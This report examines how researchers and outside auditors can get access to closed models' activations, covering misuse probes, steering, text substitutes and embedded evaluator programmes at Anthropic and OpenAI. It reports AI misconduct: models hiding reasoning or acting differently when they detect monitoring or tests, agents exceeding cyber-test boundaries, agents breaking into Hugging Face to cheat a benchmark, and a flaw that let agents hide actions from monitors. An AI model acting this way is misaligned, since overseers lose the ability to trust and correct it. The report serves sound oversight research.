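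The difficulty is combining the tokens' scores. Suppose 100 tokens of a million-token prompt describe an attack and score +4, while the rest score −1. The average is −0.9995, so averaging would miss the attack. Taking the highest score would catch it, but in a harmless prompt of that length, any of the million tokens could also score high by chance. The probe that Kramár and colleagues selected takes a weighted average over every run of ten tokens and uses the highest average.

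| Detector | Attacks missed in long prompts | Harmless long prompts flagged | Disguised attacks missed | Weighted error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe, average over all tokens | 99.1% | 0.5% | 47.6% | 6.18% |
| Attention probe, trained on short prompts | 87.9% | 0.0% | 43.4% | 3.53% |
| Selected probe, ten-token averages | 3.0% | 1.2% | 42.5% | 2.64% |
| Attention probe, also trained on long prompts | 1.3% | 1.2% | 35.5% | 2.38% |
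| Gemini 2.5 Flash, reading the text | 6.1% | 0.7% | 20.7% | 2.04% |

(The weighted error counts a false alarm on ordinary traffic ten times as heavily as a missed attack. In the disguised attacks, a language model had rewritten the request as part of a story.)

A researcher with a small activation allowance can therefore train on short texts and do almost as well on long ones, as long as the server combines the scores sensibly. If the server had returned only the average score, the researcher would have missed nearly every long attack.

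Weight editing also has substitutes that leave the shared weights unchanged. A restricted graph can imitate a change to a weight matrix, and so can a LoRA adapter within a shared batch. Blum and colleagues' survey includes SAKE, a method that edits a model's knowledge by steering its activations. A client limited to adding a fixed vector can do less, because adding the same vector for every input is equivalent to changing a layer's bias.

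### Technique by level of access

Each access column below covers that kind of access alone. "Fixed tools" means the provider wrote the tool and the client chooses only prompts and settings. "Client vectors" means the client can supply vectors for probing and steering but can't download activations.

| Technique | Text only | Fixed tools | Client vectors | Restricted graph | Shared batch? | Main exposure |
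|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Linear probe | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Activations, if the client chooses many vectors |
| Steering vector | No | Yes | Yes | Yes | Yes | Weaker refusals |
| Conditional steering | No | Yes | Yes, if the server offers the test | Yes | Yes | Weaker refusals |
| SAE features | No | Yes | One feature at a time | Yes, with an SAE on the server | Yes, but uses much memory | Near-copies of activations |
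| Logit lens | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes, preferably after the answer | Output matrix |
| Activation patching | No | Yes | No | Yes | Yes | Little, if only effects return |
| Attention patterns | No | Yes, as summaries | No | Yes, if the server exposes scores | Yes, with special attention code | Attention weights |
| Gradient attribution | No | Yes | No | Yes, with backward passes | No | Weights, if raw gradients return |
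| Circuit tracing | No | Yes, after costly training | No | Partly | No | Internal wiring |
| Training probes or SAEs | No | Yes, on the server | No | Yes | Collection only | Activations in bulk, if downloaded |
| Weight editing | No | Prepared versions only | Bias changes only | Yes, by imitation | Yes | Weaker refusals |

For a closed model, the fixed-tools column shows the most techniques still working, but this depends on engineers building and maintaining a dozen tools. A restricted graph supports nearly as many techniques through one interface, but is much harder for the provider to secure.

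### One lie-detection request, two ways

Suppose a researcher has trained a lie-detection probe for layer 16 of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and wants to test it on a sales conversation. The request might look like this:

```
prompt:  You are selling a car with a faulty gearbox.
         The buyer asks whether it has any problems. ...
probe:   layer 16, residual stream
         vector (4,096 numbers), constant -1.5
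score:   answer tokens, highest ten-token average
```

The server checks the layer number and the vector, then processes the 300-token prompt alongside other clients' tokens. At each later step, it finds this answer's row and calculates the probe's score.

With vectors shortened to three numbers, one such calculation could be

w = (0.5, −1, 2), h = (2, 1, 1.5)

s = 1 − 1 + 3 − 1.5 = 1.5

The server averages the last ten scores and stores the highest average so far. An answer of 200 tokens produces 199 scores, because generation stops before the last token passes through the model. The server then returns the text and the highest average.

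In the other version, the researcher asks for the layer-16 activations and applies the probe at home:

| | Probe on the server | Activations downloaded |
|---|---|---|
| Sent | Prompt (about 1.2 KB) and probe (8 KB) | Prompt (about 1.2 KB) and layer number |
| Returned | Answer (about 0.8 KB) and one score | Answer (about 0.8 KB) and 199 activations (1.63 MB) |
| Returned for 1,000 conversations | About 0.8 MB | About 1.63 GB |
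| To try a different probe | Send the transcript again | Reuse the downloaded activations |

Both versions give the same score, apart from rounding. Under a limit of 10 MB a day, downloading the activations for 1,000 conversations would take more than five months, while the scores would easily fit within the limit.

Downloaded activations are more useful than scores alone if the probe turns out to be wrong. A score of 1.5 becomes 0.82 on a scale from 0 to 1, but that means an 82% chance of a lie only if the researcher has calibrated the probe on similar conversations. The probe may be responding to talk of car faults or to sales patter rather than to lying. The researcher can check with control conversations, such as one where an honest seller describes the same car or one where a novelist writes a dishonest character. These tests work equally well with scores alone. If the probe fails them,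 the researcher has to train a new one, which requires either the activations or a training tool on the server.

### Probes that Google and Anthropic run themselves

The probes used in production on closed models belong to the provider. Kramár and colleagues' findings informed Google's misuse probes for Gemini, but the error rates in the table come from test sets, not live traffic.

Cunningham, Wei and colleagues (2026), in *Constitutional Classifiers++*, describe Anthropic's system for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which looks for attempts to get help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. A linear probe scores every exchange as the model writes. If the score passes a threshold, a separate classifier, fine-tuned from the smaller model Claude Haiku 4.5, reads the text. The system then combines their scores:

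z = 0.55 z_probe + 0.45 z_classifier

The probe smooths its scores with a running average, so the server needs to store only one number per conversation between tokens.

Cunningham and colleagues ran the system on real traffic in December 2025 as a shadow deployment, which normally means its classifications don't affect users. Per million exchanges, the probe passed about 55,000 (5.5%) to the classifier, and the system flagged 500 (0.05%) for refusal.

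An earlier version used a small text classifier for the first stage. That classifier cost about a third as much to run as the second, which read about 10% of traffic. If reading everything with the second classifier costs 1, then

earlier version: 1/3 + 0.10 ≈ 0.43

with the probe: 0 + 0.055 ≈ 0.055

The probe itself uses negligible compute, so the new system needs about an eighth as much compute as the old one. This matches the saving Cunningham and colleagues report.

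There is less evidence that it is also safer. Testers found one serious weakness in about 198,000 attempts, compared with five in 569,000 against the earlier version. At the earlier rate, they would have found about 1.7 on average, so the difference could be due to chance.

*Scientists Have Found a New Way to Control AI's Behavior* (Booth) reports that by November 2026, Anthropic was using probes as guardrails to flag possible trouble before an answer reaches the user. These systems are good evidence that probes can work at scale, but researchers outside the companies can't use them to investigate their own questions. A user who triggers a probe may see a refusal but can't see the score, choose the probe or learn which activations it read.

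### Public steering services, open and closed

Public steering of a closed model has been brief or restricted. In 2024, Anthropic released *Golden Gate Claude*, a version of Claude 3 Sonnet with a feature for the Golden Gate Bridge turned up, and let people talk to it for 24 hours. Users couldn't pick another feature or change its strength. Anthropic had presented it as a temporary research demonstration, so its closure is weak evidence about whether steering is safe to offer.

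Anthropic also offered selected developers a trial interface with a subset of Claude's features, as described in The Decoder's *Anthropic's "Beta Steering API" offers developers a sneak peek at the future*. Developers had to share their projects and give feedback, and the company reserved the right to change or end the service at any time. It is unclear whether anyone outside Anthropic can still use it.

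Goodfire's interface is deprecated, which leaves Neuronpedia and NDIF as the main public services. A researcher who needs such a service today has to study an open-weight model.

### What text can replace

Some questions can be answered without activations. To find out which words in a prompt matter, a client can delete them one at a time and see how the answer changes. This is a rough substitute for gradient attribution, and it works on any model.

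It works much better with token probabilities. Suppose deleting a word lowers the chance of "yes" from 50% to 45%. A service that returns probabilities shows this in two requests. Without them, the client has to resample, which means sending the same prompt many times and counting the answers. For a true probability p and n samples, the typical error is

√(p(1 − p) ÷ n)

With 2,000 samples of each prompt, each estimate is off by about 1.1 percentage points, and the difference between the two estimates is off by about 1.6. A five-point change is then fairly clear, but detecting it takes 4,000 requests. Testing 200 words this way would take about 400,000 requests. GPT-6 Astra doesn't return token probabilities, so its users would have to estimate them by sampling like this.

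Prefilling gives the client more control by letting it write the start of the model's answer, which the model then continues. In the car example, the client could add "To be honest, the gearbox is" after the seller's reply and compare how likely the model is to continue with "fine" or "faulty". If the provider shows the model's reasoning and accepts prefilled text, the client can also keep the first few sentences of the reasoning and resample the rest to find where the model settled on its answer. Both tests measure what the model writes after an interruption, which may not reflect what it was computing before.

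Another substitute is to give the text to an open-weight model and probe that model. Blum and colleagues cite a deployment at Rakuten, a Japanese internet company, that uses SAE probes on such a "sidecar" model to detect personal information. This is sensible when the evidence is in the text, as a name or address is, but it can't reveal whether the closed model internally represented its answer as false.

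Language models that read the text can recognise harmful requests as accurately as probes that read activations. Kramár and colleagues write that one of their probes outperforms all the language models they tested, but in their main results Gemini 2.5 Flash and Gemini 2.5 Pro have the lowest weighted errors, and the uncertainties are wide. The probes' clear advantage is that they cost less than a ten-thousandth as much as the language models.

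Activations seem to contain information that text classifiers miss. On about 7,000 exchanges from attempts to break Anthropic's safeguards, Cunningham and colleagues found that a probe combined with a text classifier stopped more attacks than two text classifiers combined. The probe's rankings also agreed less with the text classifiers' rankings than the text classifiers' rankings agreed with each other. They chose the best weighting for each pair on the test data, which inflates the results, but they did this for both combinations.

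Text is least reliable when the model has a reason to leave something out. Booth reports that models can be selective in their written reasoning when they detect signs of being monitored, and that they increasingly do the work without writing it out. Even a thousand samples from such a model may all omit the same information.

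## How can outside auditors get deeper access than the public?

A provider that won't let the public read or edit a closed model's activations may still let a few outside auditors do so. The company's safety claims are more credible if someone else can check them, and auditors are few enough to vet and supervise.

### Why auditors want more than text

*Black-Box Access is Insufficient for Rigorous AI Audits* (Casper, Ezell and colleagues, 2024) makes the best-known case for deeper access. A black-box auditor can only send prompts and read the answers, while a white-box auditor can also use the weights, activations and gradients. Casper and colleagues also want auditors to see training data, source code and the company's own test results, which they call outside-the-box access.

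Their central argument is that prompts can reveal failures but can't show that there are none. If an auditor tries 10,000 randomly chosen prompts and sees no failures, the true failure rate could still be about 3 in 10,000, the upper end of a 95% confidence interval. At that rate, a service that answers 100 million similar prompts a day would fail on 30,000 of them. Random prompts would also probably never find a backdoor, a hidden behaviour that appears only after a particular trigger.

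White-box access makes the search for failures more efficient. Gradients show which changes to a prompt bring the model closer to failing. The auditor can also skip the prompt and edit activations directly, which Casper and colleagues call a latent space attack. If the model behaves well even under such edits, the auditor has more reason to trust it. A failure is harder to interpret, because there may be no prompt that produces the edited activations.

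One of their examples is a model that might flatter users by agreeing with their politics. The auditor trains a classifier to tell from the activations whether a user has claimed to be conservative or liberal. If the classifier can't, the model is unlikely to be tailoring its answers to the user's politics. But the classifier will usually succeed, because a capable model's activations will almost certainly encode what a user has just said, and this shows only that the model has the information. To learn whether the model uses it, the auditor would have to edit the activations and see if the answer changes.

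Bucknall and Trager (2023), in *Structured Access for Third-Party Research on Frontier AI Models*, start from what researchers need for safety work on closed models. They distinguish between sampling from a model, fine-tuning it, inspecting its internals and modifying them. A provider can grant each kind of access separately. For example, an auditor who trains probes needs to inspect activations but not modify them.

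Black-box tests also have advantages. *From Transparency to Accountability and Back* (2024) treats black-box access as the necessary minimum because it works on any kind of model and measures what the system actually does. Those measurements are less reliable if a model behaves differently when it detects a test. Charnock, Tlaie and colleagues (2026) note in *Expanding External Access to Frontier AI Models for Dangerous Capability Evaluations* that Apollo Research, which tests models for deceptive behaviour, raised this concern about Claude Sonnet 4.5's low deception rates.

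Three of Casper's co-authors worked at Apollo Research, which would benefit from more access, but their argument about finite testing doesn't depend on who makes it. It is less certain how much activation access would improve a real audit, because many of the techniques they describe were still experimental in 2024.

### Security objections and replies

AI companies worry that auditors working inside their offices could take proprietary information to rivals, according to Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review*. The worry is reasonable, because METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, now has agreements with both Anthropic and OpenAI, and its staff could unintentionally pass on what they have learned. Casper and colleagues reply that employees may be a greater risk, because AI companies regularly recruit researchers from one another. OpenAI's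 *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists its protocols for auditors, which include conflict disclosures and cooling-off periods.

Another objection is that auditors could steal or reconstruct the weights. Casper and colleagues answer that an API can run white-box methods while the weights stay on the provider's servers. They acknowledge that an auditor could still reconstruct parameters from some of what the API returns, such as the inputs and outputs of a linear layer. They propose letting the provider object to a specific request and having someone adjudicate. This is better than a blanket refusal, but the adjudicator would need to understand both the audit and the attack.

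In 2026 providers gained a more concrete objection to giving outside auditors deeper access. OpenAI (2026) disclosed that two outside testing partners had found incidents in which models went beyond the intended boundaries of cybersecurity tests. After its own incidents in third-party environments, Anthropic asked every organisation that tests its pre-release models with reduced cyber safeguards to adopt a set of security practices, according to its *Improving our alignment and security efforts*.

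These incidents are a reason to control where a powerful model runs and what it can reach, but not a specific reason against reading its activations. Keeping the tests in-house doesn't fully prevent such incidents either. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* reports that in July 2026, OpenAI's own agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity benchmark.

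Supervising auditors also takes staff time. Charnock and colleagues suggest appointing one person to coordinate each evaluation and using standard terms, so the two sides don't have to negotiate everything from scratch.

### Where the auditor's code runs

Providers can choose among several arrangements, which differ mainly in how much they have to trust the auditor's code:

| Arrangement | Who writes the code | Where it runs | What leaves | Who reviews it |
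|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dedicated copy | Auditor | A separate copy of the model on the provider's servers | Whatever the auditor downloads, within set limits | Usually nobody beforehand, but the provider can keep logs |
| On-site work | Auditor | The provider's machines | A report | The provider, before publication |
| Staff-run tests | Auditor | The provider's machines | Results agreed in advance | The provider's staff, who check both code and results |
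| Secure enclave | Auditor or provider, with both agreeing on the final version | Protected memory that neither side can read | Only what the agreed code releases | Both sides, before the test |

A dedicated copy protects other clients and lets the auditor run eagerly without slowing anyone down. Take the 70-billion-parameter model on eight GPUs. Six weeks of use comes to

8 GPUs × 24 hours × 42 days = 8,064 GPU-hours

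At an assumed price of $3 per GPU-hour, that is about $24,000, a small expense for a company that trains such models. Larger models would cost more. But an auditor who can run arbitrary hooks can read the weights, as researchers could on Anthropic's Garçon. The provider can reduce this risk by accepting only a restricted graph and giving the auditor an account that expires automatically.

On-site work lets the provider control the auditor's equipment as well. Casper and colleagues point to the International Atomic Energy Agency, which employs more than 300 inspectors from about 80 countries to visit nuclear facilities. AI companies have much less experience with such visits, but from 21 July to 11 August 2026, OpenAI hosted one researcher each from METR and Redwood Research to examine the system that monitors its internal agents. OpenAI had someone accompany them and gave them devices that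 never left the premises. They could see internal code and documentation and talk to some technical staff.

The pilot uncovered several new vulnerabilities, including one that agents could have used to hide hundreds of their actions from monitoring. OpenAI says it has patched all that affected its production safeguards, but METR and Redwood hadn't verified the fixes. OpenAI received a 61-page report, while the public got a broad summary. OpenAI could redact sensitive information, and the two organisations couldn't independently disclose what it had removed. The pilot is good evidence that outsiders can find serious flaws under close supervision. But it examined a monitoring system, so it doesn't show whether on-site access to activations would be as productive.

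When staff run the tests, the auditor has no direct access to the real model. Casper and colleagues describe a proposal in which auditors get full access to mock versions of a model and its data, develop their tests on these, and then submit the tests to be run on the real ones.

Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a closed model internally distinguishes true statements from false ones. The auditor writes code to train a probe on Llama-3.1-8B, using 1,000 labelled statements. That probe wouldn't work on the closed model, whose activations have a different width and different directions, so the auditor sends the provider the training code and the statements. The provider's staff check that the code doesn't hide raw activations in its output. They then train a probe at each of, say, 80 layers and test each one on 200 statements held out of training. This produces 16,000 scores, or 32 kilobytes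 at two bytes each.

Having the provider's staff run the auditor's tests exposes very little about the model, but the auditor has to wait for them to try each new idea. Casper and colleagues warn that developers who know a black-box test can change the model's answers to pass it without fixing the underlying problem. Staff-run tests create a similar temptation because the provider sees each test before running it. The auditor also has to trust that the staff used the right model and reported every result.

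### What attestation proves

A secure enclave could remove some of this need for trust. It uses confidential computing to keep the auditor's test hidden from the provider and the provider's weights hidden from the auditor. Before sending the test, the auditor asks the hardware for an attestation, a signed statement of what software it is running. In outline:

1. The auditor sends a random number, so that nobody can reuse an old statement.
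2. The processor computes a hash of the software loaded into the enclave.
3. It signs the hash and the random number with a key tied to the chip by its manufacturer.
4. The auditor checks the signature and compares the hash with that of the software both sides agreed to run.

If everything matches, the auditor encrypts the test so that only the enclave can read it. If the model runs on confidential GPUs, the auditor also needs an attestation from each GPU, and the data must stay encrypted as it moves between the processor and the GPUs.

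Attestation shows that genuine hardware loaded the agreed software, but not that the software is safe. Software that accepts arbitrary hooks would still expose the weights, so both sides have to review the code closely or restrict what it can do and return.

Attestation alone also does not show that the enclave contains the model that customers use. The software can include a hash of the weights in its results, but the auditor needs something to compare it with, such as an attestation from the public servers. Someone with physical access to the machine may find a way to tamper with the hardware, and the provider under audit has that access if the enclave is in its own data centre.

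Charnock and colleagues think enclaves and similar tools must become more efficient on large computations before companies can rely on them at scale. Enclaves also require all parties to be online at the same time. For now, they are more promising for running a fixed, agreed test than for supporting weeks of exploratory work.

### Access before the embedding programmes

Most outside evaluations have given auditors little of this deeper access. Casper and colleagues wrote in 2024 that, as far as the public knew, voluntary audits of leading closed models had mostly relied on black-box access. In Future of Life Institute's *Indicator Survey Responses* (2025), OpenAI named the US and UK AI safety institutes, METR, Apollo Research and Pattern Labs as testers of its o3 model. In January 2026, Charnock and colleagues found that evaluators were still often limited to black-box access, though some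 could also read the model's chain of thought, the reasoning it writes before answering.

Apollo Research and the UK AI Security Institute had less than a week with Claude Sonnet 4.5. Activation access would have been hard to use in that time because they would have had to collect data, train probes and check the probes on controls.

If an evaluation report mentions only "grey-box access", the auditor could have received anything from token probabilities to activations. Charnock and colleagues count reading neuron activations as grey-box access and changing them as white-box. Casper and colleagues also define grey-box access to include activations, but in their summary of techniques they list interpretability as possible only with white-box or near-white-box access.

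### Embedded evaluators at Anthropic

In September 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, proposed bringing outside evaluators into AI companies, and OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, promised them "employee-like access" at OpenAI. A month later, Anthropic announced that it had given METR such access. According to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*, six METR employees have company hardware, office space and roughly the same access to internal systems as Anthropic's own risk assessment teams.

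Reuters reports that customer data, legally privileged information and model architecture are off limits to METR. UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access*, relaying TechCrunch, instead says Anthropic can ask METR to remove these from its publications. Neither account mentions activations, but the difference matters for access to them. Ordinary hooks reveal the architecture, so they would be hard to reconcile with a ban on seeing it. If UA.News is right, METR could use hooks and leave those details out of its reports.

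Anthropic can't veto METR's findings on risks, incidents and its practices. It can require narrow redactions, which METR may challenge publicly without revealing the redacted information. SecureBio, a biosecurity nonprofit reviewing one chapter of Anthropic's August risk report, has less freedom because it needs approval to publish. Anthropic is also working with Faculty, a business owned by Accenture. Tom's Guide notes that Anthropic will pay for this work and already had a commercial partnership with Accenture, which makes Faculty less independent than an evaluator that funds its own work.

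### Embedded evaluators at OpenAI

OpenAI announced agreements with four organisations on 16 November. The blogger thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, quotes most of the terms:

| Organisation | What it will examine | What it may use |
|---|---|---|
| METR | Misaligned behaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run | Samples from model checkpoints, transcripts and monitoring records |
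| Apollo Research | Whether models could covertly work against OpenAI | Selected models and checkpoints, training data, monitoring systems and flagged behaviour |
| Transluce | The quality and coverage of OpenAI's alignment tests | Selected models, test results, transcripts and safety documents |
| Goodfire | Unwanted behaviour during training | Its own interpretability platform, applied to OpenAI's models |

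Only Goodfire's terms clearly involve the model's internals. IT之家's *OpenAI 与 Goodfire 达成 AI 安全合作，此前曾探讨超 50 亿美元收购*, a Chinese news report, states that Goodfire will have access to internal signals from training and use them to analyse the model's computations. It doesn't specify whether these signals include raw activations, whether Goodfire can edit them, or what data may leave OpenAI. Apollo's terms include tools for independent testing, which could in principle also cover activations.

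Goodfire is also the hardest of the four to consider an independent auditor. It will report mainly to OpenAI's own researchers, though it plans to publish some findings. IT之家 cites a report that OpenAI had considered buying the company for more than $5 billion. Goodfire's work may well make OpenAI's models safer, but the public will get less information than if its main job were to publish an assessment.

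OpenAI's terms fall short of Altman's promise. Transluce, a nonprofit research lab, writes in *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* that its access "is not comparable to" an employee's. The pilot had not started as of late November; Transluce's staff will work on site for six weeks from early December. They can read raw chains of thought but can't publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally. They can ask for more access, and Transluce will report publicly which requests OpenAI approved and declined.

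Apollo Research will have six people at OpenAI for four months, according to *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (Apollo Research, 2026). OpenAI can withhold information from them because of security risks, technical difficulty or intellectual property (Mother Jones, *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all*, 2026). These exceptions could easily cover activations, because releasing them raises all three concerns.

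In Boise State Public Radio's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026), Sydney Von Arx, founder of the AI safety group Nightingale, criticises the limits on talking to staff and the lack of access to OpenAI's internal Slack messages. OpenAI replies that assessors can ask to speak to people it hasn't approved in advance, that no standards for embedded evaluations exist yet, and that it expects to deepen the relationships over time. However, the published terms don't commit OpenAI to giving assessors employee-like access.

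These conversations help even an auditor who has access to activations. A researcher who helped train the model may know which layers the company's own probes use, or remember an odd result that nobody followed up.

### What the rules ask for

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice asks the companies that sign it to give outside evaluators "appropriate" access, information and time. According to Charnock and colleagues, appropriate can mean "best practice", "the state of the art" or "other more innovative processes", but the code doesn't spell out what these involve. They propose an interpretation:

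| Standard in the code | Proposed model access | Proposed information |
|---|---|---|
| Best practice | Black-box | Minimal |
| State of the art | Grey-box, which may include reading activations | Substantial |
| More innovative processes | White-box, including editing activations | Comprehensive |

On this interpretation, a company could meet the code's lowest standard without showing anyone its model's activations. The interpretation isn't official, and Charnock and colleagues expect the standards to change over time. The code is more specific about time. It says at least 20 business days is appropriate for most model evaluations, about four times as long as the testers of Claude Sonnet 4.5 had.

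OpenAI says its new assessments support its commitments under the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, according to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*. The accord includes independent assessments of safety controls, but it is voluntary.

AEF-1, a standard from the AI Evaluator Forum, requires that auditors get enough technical access to assess the characteristics being evaluated. An auditor who checks how often a model refuses harmful requests may need only text. One who checks a company's claim that its probes detect deception would need at least the probes' scores, and would also need the activations the probes read to find out what they miss.
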